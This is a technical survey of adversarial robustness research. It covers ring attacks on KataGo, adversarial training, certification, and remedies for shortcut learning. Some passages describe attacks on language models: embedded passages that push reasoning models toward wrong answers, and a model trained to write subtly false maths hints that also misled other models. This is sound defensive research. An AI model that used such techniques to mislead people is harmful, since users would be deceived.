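The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search (looking ahead at possible moves). A simple rule about passing stopped it completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

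The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary reaches an unfamiliar position through legal moves rather than by perturbing an input, so this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The weakness extends beyond one copy of KataGo. Without further training, the adversary beat two other superhuman programs in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

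Average skill and worst-case skill can differ this much because they depend on different positions. Suppose a program misjudges rings every time, but rings decide only one in 100,000 of the games it plays against itself. Fixing the flaw would improve its results in those games by a thousandth of a percentage point, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent who can create a ring in 97 games out of 100 will win those 97. Self-play can miss such flaws, even though each side is trying to win, because both sides misjudge the same positions.

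### Three defences in Go

Late in 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang's group then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was more of this training. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was causing the weakness. The table shows how new adversaries did against the first two defences. The search column gives roughly how many positions the defender examined before each move.

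| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Defender's search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Trap in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
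| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the network's design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training against an opponent that plays just like the program does little to encourage exploration.

The defences helped somewhat, since each defender beat the adversaries it had trained against and the attackers' win rates at the highest search settings are well below 97%. But the defenders seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. A person would find the new rings only slightly different and no harder to defend against.

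Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most fields. The program plays far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and being hard to exploit doesn't conflict with playing well. These results are strong evidence that robustness doesn't come automatically with skill, although they don't show how much effort robustness would take in other fields.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

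Howe's group tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models sometimes resist attacks better, but not always. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and when the task was to compare word lengths, size made no difference.

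They also compared what each side has to spend when the defender uses adversarial training. If A is the computing power an attacker needs to keep a fixed success rate, and D is what the defender spends on training, their measurements roughly follow

A ∝ D^k, with k below 1

At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, attackers could keep up with a defender by increasing their compute by a smaller factor than the defender did. If the compute an attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used four times as much would only force the attacker to use twice as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of very large models could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

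Giving a model more time to reason looks more promising, at least when the rules are clear. Zaremba's group at OpenAI gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini maths problems along with a passage they were supposed to ignore, which an attacker had written to make them answer 42, for instance. As the models spent longer reasoning, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, although nobody had trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning helped less reliably when the rules were ambiguous. For some requests where people disagree about what a policy allows, the attacker kept finding wordings that succeeded, however long the model reasoned.

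*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also helps smaller open models, but makes models less robust if an attacker has access to the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data, so models that are already fairly robust gain the most. Lee's group found that on problems containing irrelevant text, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, though this may be because harder problems take longer.

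Search plays a similar role in Go, where it has clear limits. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the ring adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Searching more made the attack less reliable, but the search still relied on the same faulty evaluation of rings.

A model that makes fewer ordinary mistakes can therefore still fail when someone searches for its weak points. The irrelevant rules that barely affected GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not found through such a search. In *Seirênes* (2026), by contrast, one model learned to write hints that led another to wrong answers on maths problems. The hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used in the training. They usually began with a correct step and then introduced a false one, so some might mislead people too.

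## Training against worst-case perturbations

If a search can find inputs that a network gets wrong, a developer can run the same search during training and teach the network the right answers. This is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single problem. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while theirs minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

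minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ can be any perturbation within the budget ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training on the results of that attack.

### A search inside the training loop

The usual inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random image x′ within the budget and repeats the update

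x′ ← project(x′ + α · sign(g))

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and α is the step size. Each step is a small fast-gradient-sign step. The projection then moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

In a two-pixel example, the image (0.60, 0.40) belongs to class +1. A linear classifier gives it the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.80, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) = 0.37. With a budget of 0.1, the first pixel can lie between 0.50 and 0.70 and the second between 0.30 and 0.50. The loss rises when the first pixel falls and the second rises, so from a random start of (0.62, 0.45), a step of size α = 0.08 leads to (0.54, 0.53). The second pixel is now above its limit, and the projection moves the image to (0.54, 0.50). One more update reaches the corner (0.50, 0.50), where the score is 0.50 and the loss is 0.47.

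No permitted image is worse than that corner. For a linear classifier with weights w, Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give the worst loss exactly:

ln(1 + exp(−y(w · x) + ε‖w‖₁))

Here the exponent is −0.80 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.50, which matches the result of the search.

The outer update uses (0.50, 0.50) as an ordinary training example with the original label. With a learning rate of 1, it changes the weights from (2, −1) to (2.19, −0.81) and raises the worst-case score from 0.50 to 0.69. An ordinary update on the unaltered image would give weights of (2.19, −0.88) and a worst-case score of 0.66. It would also increase ‖w‖₁ from 3 to 3.06, so an attack of the same size could lower the score slightly more, whereas the adversarial update leaves ‖w‖₁ at 3.

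This update ignores that the worst image changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for deep networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry's group. To check the search, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but they did not prove that worse images don't exist.

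Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every step of the search needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry's group used seven steps on CIFAR-10. Ten later became common, which makes a training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). A single large step would take much less, but when large perturbations were allowed, the networks learned to resist only that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, reduced the total computation by 8% to 25% by starting with a period of ordinary training.

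Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Small networks that could classify MNIST digits after ordinary training predicted the same digit for every image after adversarial training.

### How the choice of attack changes the score

On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry's group trained adversarially classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 depended on the attack.

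| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD examples made for a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary network | 86.0% |

Someone who tried only the last attack would conclude that the network was almost immune.

Some defences make attacks fail by hiding the gradient, which researchers call gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Suppose the two-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing its score. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the image (0.50, 0.50) still gets a score of 0.50. An attacker can get around this defence by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on obfuscated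 gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and one partly.

AutoAttack makes such mistakes less likely by running four attacks, including versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and a search that uses no gradients. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses it to rank published defences. It generally excludes networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation while classifying, since these features often make attacks harder to run without making the network more robust. On an early version of its leaderboard, four defences with at least 89% ordinary accuracy had a robust accuracy below 1.5%. The network of Mądry's group scored 44.0%, close to the original figure.

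AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses. One recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The defence had 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Perturbations made to fool it also looked like the target class, as researchers had previously seen with robust networks.

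Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence's randomness and its rule for combining answers made the loss so jagged that gradient searches got stuck. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. They then attacked a version that averaged the answers and applied the resulting perturbations to the real defence, which cut accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws reduced it to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

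Attacks can also contain bugs. In an earlier version of that report, a bug let perturbations exceed the budget, and one of the defence's developers found it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

A smaller correction changed the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations by adding an operation to a trained network, seemed to raise one network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. But RobustBench lists the modified network's accuracy as 68.94% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which is lower than the unmodified network's score.

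### The best results so far

The table shows some of the leading CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, using the leaderboard's figures.

| Year | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

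*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the 2024 network first, so the leaderboard's best result had not improved in two years. On ImageNet, where the budget is half as large (4/255), the top entry in Croce and colleagues' list is a network from the MIMIR project (first posted in December 2023), with 78.6% ordinary and 59.7% robust accuracy. The top entries are not necessarily records. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which is missing from that list, reported about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet after training on a web-scale collection of images.

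Bartoldson's group got its result by working out how best to spend computing power. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the loss with

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and the other letters are constants. The formula suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and too few images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Converted into accuracy, it implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

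Even getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which the researchers equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹. Extrapolating a fitted curve a billionfold is risky, and the estimate assumes methods don't improve.

The researchers suspected that 90% might be the limit because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified, and the group judged 727 of them invalid. In some, a different object had clearly appeared. People would average about 90% on the whole test, assuming they classified all the other images correctly. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. Three team members are a small and unusual sample, but the result fits the finding that perturbations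 made for robust networks also change what people see.

### Do robust networks see what people see?

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether that agreement means that robust networks divide images into categories as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they used an image generator and four robust ImageNet networks to search for pictures that one network confidently put in one class and another network put in a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for these 1,008 pictures.

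The four networks agreed with people at rates between 48.6% and 51.3% on pictures made so that two networks would label them differently. People chose between those two labels, so each answer matched exactly one of the two networks, and the average rate had to be 50%. The figures show only that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So robust networks match some human judgements but also make mistakes that people don't, and some of those mistakes are common to different robust networks.

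### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict, using an artificial task much like the following one. One input equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of another 1,024 inputs is only slightly informative, with an average of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every input by 0.2 can reverse the sign of all their averages, which makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.2 can't flip the sign of the first input, so a robust classifier has to rely on that input and accept 95% accuracy.

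The faint inputs are non-robust features. Accuracy and robustness conflict in this task because the faint inputs carry information that the strong input lacks. This conflict need not arise in every task. On the two spheres, one rule is both perfectly accurate and robust, and people recognise objects well without relying on most patterns this faint.

In practice, robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary network of exactly the same design was available, the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against l2 perturbations of 0.5, the average drop was 4.0 points.

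More training data can improve both ordinary and robust accuracy. Gowal's group trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images, and the extra images raised ordinary accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. A larger network also helps. The group's smaller WideResNet-28-10, also trained with extra images, reached only 89.5% ordinary accuracy and 62.8% robust accuracy.

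A 2023 network of that smaller design, trained with artificial images, reached 92.4% ordinary and 67.3% robust accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy is 3.6 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for the same design with ordinary training. This gap understates the loss, because the ordinarily trained network had no extra images. The network from Mądry's group lost 7.9 points and was much less robust. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, almost 6 points more than the most robust network. Much of the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore came from using too little data and networks that were too small, but nobody has shown that more data and larger networks would remove the rest.

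### A guarantee from random noise

Even the strongest attack can only show that a network fails, not that it is robust. Certification methods prove that no perturbation within a given limit can change the network's answer. One of them, randomised smoothing, works with networks of any size. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer.

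Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "cow", where p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common answer remains "cow" for every perturbation with an l2 norm below the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the formula that links errors in noise to the distance to a flat boundary. For an ordinary network it is only an estimate, because the boundary may curve. Randomised smoothing turns it into a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Perturbing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the cloud, the one with a flat edge directly in the cloud's path stops containing most of the cloud after the smallest shift.

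For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "cow". We can then be 99% confident that the true share of "cow" labels is at least about 98%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.05, or about 0.51. Even if the network had labelled all 1,000 copies "cow", the radius would be only 0.65. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

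Classifying one picture takes 1,000 passes through the network, and the guarantee has a 1% chance of being wrong. It also means only that the answer won't change, so wrong answers can be certified too.

The guarantee also applies only to changes that are small in the l2 norm. A small colour picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.0092, or just over two brightness steps, already gives an l2 norm of 0.51. The usual l-infinity budget allows eight steps. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same l2 radius allows a change of only about a third of a step if every value changes equally. A slight rotation or fog can change many pixels by much more than this.

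### Perturbations not used in training

Adversarial training has the same limitation and provides no guarantee. Training a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm includes perturbations with l2 norms of up to 1.74, but none that changes a single value by 0.5. That change has an l2 norm of only 0.5 but is about 16 times the training limit for any one value.

Mądry's group tested their networks on perturbations outside the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the l-infinity budget passed the 0.3 used in training. The same network seemed to withstand l2 perturbations of up to 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people. But its true l2 robustness may be much lower, because the test used PGD, and such MNIST networks can learn to round pixel values, which hides the gradient that PGD follows.

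When fog is thickest, adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more than Yin's group measured. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with fog this thick. An ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

Adversarial training can raise average accuracy over many corruptions on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't always do so on larger images. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an average accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for a wider network trained against l-infinity perturbations.

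## Finding and removing reliance on accidental correlations

To test whether a network relies on an accidental cue, such as the grass behind a cow, researchers change the cue, keep everything else the same, and check whether the network's answer changes. Robust accuracy does not show whether a network relies on such cues.

### Changing one cue at a time

To test how much a model relies on backgrounds, researchers often use ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. They cut out each object and paste it onto a background from another picture, which is of the same class in one version of the test and chosen at random in the other. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second is called the background gap. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the pasting alone can't explain the gap. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional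 Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) measured a gap for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 equal to 9.7% of its accuracy on the first version.

In text, the edit has to remove the cue without changing the right answer. For example, "The shop never opened on Tuesday" follows from "The shop was closed all week". But in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, "never" is common in contradictions, so a model might answer "contradiction" because of that word. Changing the first sentence to "The shop stayed shut on Tuesday" removes the word and keeps the right answer. If the model's probability for "contradiction" falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the word probably accounts for the difference.

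*UNMASK* automates this test. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. *UNMASK* keeps only the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then runs the model being tested on texts that contain a pattern but have a different label, because a model that relies on the pattern will still choose the usual label too often. For the patterns that remain, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern, and a second language model checks that the correct answer hasn't changed. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it clearly lowers the probability that the tested model gives to the pattern's usual label.

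This search produced ten patterns in MNLI. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, yet neither model relied on that pattern. The edits preserved the right answer in 94 of the 100 rewritten examples checked. Patterns that occur together often had to be removed together, so the measured effect of any one of them may be too large.

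Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They asked it whether hospital patients had each of 16 diseases, and changed only one word that gave the patient's gender. The medical evidence stayed the same, but the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for hypertension.

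A swap test works even if the cue matches the label in every available example because, unlike worst-group accuracy, it doesn't need naturally occurring exceptions.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Researchers can swap backgrounds or gender only after someone guesses that a model might rely on them. *UNMASK* automates the guessing, but only for patterns that a line of code can detect, which rules out most shortcuts based on topic or style. The range of guesses matters a lot. In a collection of online comments, a simple search for the ten words most strongly linked to toxicity found only insults. *UNMASK* also found mentions of six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled in the data, but missed "male" and "female".

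Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is a method for finding unsuspected cues that a network relies on when it classifies images. It computes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each region contributed to the network's answer, and groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. If all the heatmaps in a group highlight the same corner, the network may be relying on a watermark there.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried SpRAy on nine small datasets with known cues and got usable groups for five. On one set of tissue slides, SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of some of them instead of by the known cue, a difference in colour between two hospitals. On portraits, it grouped by background colour instead of gender. The black bar and background colour were probably accidental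 correlations too, but they weren't the cues the researchers had planned to test.

One shortcut can also make another harder to detect. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how readily a network learns a cue early in training. On Waterbirds, the benchmark that pairs birds with backgrounds, the network first predicted "landbird" for every image, which is correct for about 78% of the training images. The measure therefore missed the background, which the network learned later but which affected its final predictions more.

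### Rebalancing the data

Once someone has identified a cue, the simplest remedy is to break its link with the label. In the example of the 1,000 bird photographs, each type of bird appears on its matching background in 475 photographs and on the other background in 25. We could keep only 25 photographs of each of the four combinations of bird and background, or show the network each mismatched photograph 19 times as often. Either way, the background rule does no better than chance, so the rule based on the bird scores higher.

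This requires a cue label, such as "water" or "land", for every training image. It doesn't depend on what a network has already learned, but 25 photographs may have to represent a whole group. Throwing photographs away wastes most of the data, and repeating the exceptions makes them easier to memorise.

Dharmasiri and colleagues note that simple balancing is competitive with more complicated methods when cue labels are available. They also tried to do without the labels by selecting images that are difficult for networks to classify. Some of the subsets had weaker accidental correlations, but networks trained on them were not reliably more robust.

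### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa's group applied to Waterbirds in 2019, changes what training minimises:

minimise over θ: maximum over groups g of [ average loss on group g ]

This resembles adversarial training, except that the maximum is over groups of examples instead of perturbations. Switching to the single worst group at every step would make training unstable, so the method gives each group a weight q_g and updates it by

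q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss_g)

where η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Suppose the two matching groups of birds have a loss of 0.1, the two groups of exceptions have a loss of 2, and all four weights start at 0.25. With η = 0.5, one update gives the matching groups weights of 0.14 and the exceptions 0.36. The exceptions now have 72% of the total weight, compared with 5% in ordinary training.

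Group DRO needs cue labels for all training and validation images. It can start from an untrained network, but it works only while the exceptions still have a noticeable loss. If a large network memorises them, every group's loss is near zero and there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa et al. therefore added a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.2 for a group of 25 images and about 0.05 for a group of 475, so small groups get more weight in training.

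### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, finds the exceptions without cue labels for the training images:

1. Train an ordinary network for a short time.
2. List the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from the start, counting the listed images many times over.

JTT assumes that the first network has learned the shortcut and little else. If that network followed only the background, its mistakes would be exactly the 50 exceptions. If it had trained long enough to memorise those exceptions, the list of mistakes would be empty. If it had learned to recognise birds, the list would contain blurred photographs, whatever their background.

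*UNMASK* left JTT out of its test on toxic comments because BERT got only about 3% of the training comments wrong, too few for JTT to work. JTT also needs cue labels for the validation images, which people use to decide when to stop training the first network and how heavily to weight its mistakes.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, takes a network that has finished ordinary training, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Only this set and any images used to choose settings need cue labels. The images in the small set should be new to the network, because if it has memorised them, it already classifies them correctly and retraining has no errors to fix.

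The method assumes that the earlier layers already represent the intended features and that the last layer gives them too little weight. The experiments with hybrid networks support this assumption for Waterbirds, where a last layer trained on clean images removed most of the extra errors.

The original papers reported large gains on Waterbirds:

| Method | Cue labels needed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
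|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO with the size adjustment | All training and validation images | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | A balanced held-out set | 94.2% | 92.9% |

These figures come from different papers, so small differences between the methods mean little. The paper on JTT reported a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for ordinary training, almost 13 points higher than Sagawa's group had measured, probably because of how the settings were chosen. All three remedies lowered average accuracy by 3 to 4 points. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a 2024 survey, describes this kind of loss as common and points out that an accidental cue can be useful context where the correlation still holds.

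### When exceptions are scarce

Delzer and Bender repeated such tests under much harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the cue matched the label so often that each group of exceptions had only eight training and two validation images. They compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with newer methods, including counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label, as a new exception.

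The table shows worst-group accuracy when Group DRO and last-layer retraining had correct cue labels. CFKD doesn't use them.

| Task (accidental cue) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides (hospital colours) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
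| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Gains as large as those reported on Waterbirds mostly disappeared. But the comparison is not neutral. Bender helped to invent CFKD, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 images from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. Group DRO started from networks that had finished training, which isn't how people normally use it. On the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images, last-layer retraining did about as well as any other method. CFKD also failed on a second version of the tissue slides, where its worst-group accuracy was 36.2%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

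Choosing settings was a problem for nearly every method. With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on 40% of such images will get both right 16% of the time. If someone tries 20 settings that each produce a network this poor, and the networks' errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will score 100%. Methods with many settings to tune suffered most. Group DRO has few, which may be why its results were fairly steady.

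Incorrect cue labels also made results worse. In the worst case, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to a group of exceptions belonged there. On the second version of the tissue slides, Group DRO reached 75.6% with correct labels but only 38.6% with SpRAy's labels, which is worse than with no correction.

### Which gains survive a fair comparison?

Even methods that train without cue labels usually need them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tuned every method it compared with the same kind of random search over settings, then chose the final version of each by worst-group accuracy, which can't be measured without cue labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) likewise lists JTT and last-layer retraining as methods that need group labels for validation.

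The 2025 comparison ranked its own new method first on four datasets, including Waterbirds. When *UNMASK* tested that method on toxic comments, it had a worst-group accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 71.8% for simple last-layer retraining and 59.0% for BERT without any remedy. The groups came from patterns that *UNMASK* had found, and last-layer retraining did about as well as it had in an earlier study with hand-made labels (70.1%). Average accuracy fell by less than two points. This is good evidence that last-layer retraining can work without hand-made labels for the training data, at least when the cue is easy to express in code.

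Retraining the last layer didn't work on sentence pairs, where it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. The best method for sentence pairs trained a simple model on the cues alone and combined its predictions with BERT's during training, so that BERT learned what can't be predicted from the cues. With extra weight on rare groups, this method raised accuracy on a test of the word-overlap shortcut from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on that test without any correction, so better pretraining helped more than any of the corrections. But it doesn't remove every shortcut, since RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on toxic comments was 3.3 points lower than BERT's.

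*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested remedies on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue, and on eye scans and handwritten digits. The remedies improved accuracy when the accidental correlation in the training data was strong. The best results came from rebalancing the data and also dividing the network's representation into two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, with a penalty if the parts depended on each other. This combination worked better than rebalancing alone and took a similar amount of computation, but it still needs cue labels.

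Some methods try to avoid these labels altogether. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features shared by images that the network puts in the same class but that belong to different ones, such as a waterbird and a landbird misclassified as a waterbird. It then retrains the last layer so that those features no longer predict the label. The method needs a varied held-out set in which the shortcut sometimes fails, because otherwise there are no such mistakes to compare.

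Sakib's group instead adjusts a language model's answers while the model is running, based on how its preference changes from layer to layer. This corrected 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of right answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, which means much of the reliance on gender remained.

### Several cues at once

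Real data usually contain more than one accidental cue. Two classes and five yes-or-no cues make 64 possible groups, so 1,000 images would average about 16 per group, and many groups would be empty. *UNMASK* avoids this by balancing the data for each cue separately and pooling the results, but the pooled data may still be unbalanced for combinations of cues.

A remedy aimed at one cue can also let a network rely on another. *The Clever Hans Mirage* warns that this can happen even as worst-group accuracy on the targeted cue improves, and the standard benchmarks would not reveal it. Delzer and Bender's datasets each had only one intended cue, so their results don't show which methods work best when there are several.

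Even when the cues are known, correcting for them may only replace one kind of error with another. In toxic comment detection, the method that trains a separate model on the cues did worse with *UNMASK*'s patterns than with a simple list of words. For all eight identity groups, it was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned the group but less accurate on toxic ones.

### Does adversarial training also remove shortcuts?

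Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training, which is meant to protect networks against small perturbations, can make them rely more on accidental correlations. If both failures come from relying on the wrong features, fixing one might be expected to help with the other. The study compared 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet with ordinary networks of the same sizes. The 20 networks covered two sizes, l2 and l-infinity perturbations, and five budgets for each type of perturbation.

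| Test | Trained on l2 perturbations | Trained on l-infinity perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Larger background gap on ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 networks |
| Larger loss on Waterbirds when the background doesn't match | 10 of 10 networks | 6 of 10 networks |
| Relatively more sensitive to noise in the background (RIVAL10, ten classes) | Yes | Yes |
| Relatively more sensitive to noise outside the essential regions (Salient ImageNet-1M, 1,000 classes) | Yes | No |

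The effect generally grew with the perturbation budget. The background gap was 18.9% of accuracy for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest l2 budget, about twice the 9.7% for the ordinary network.

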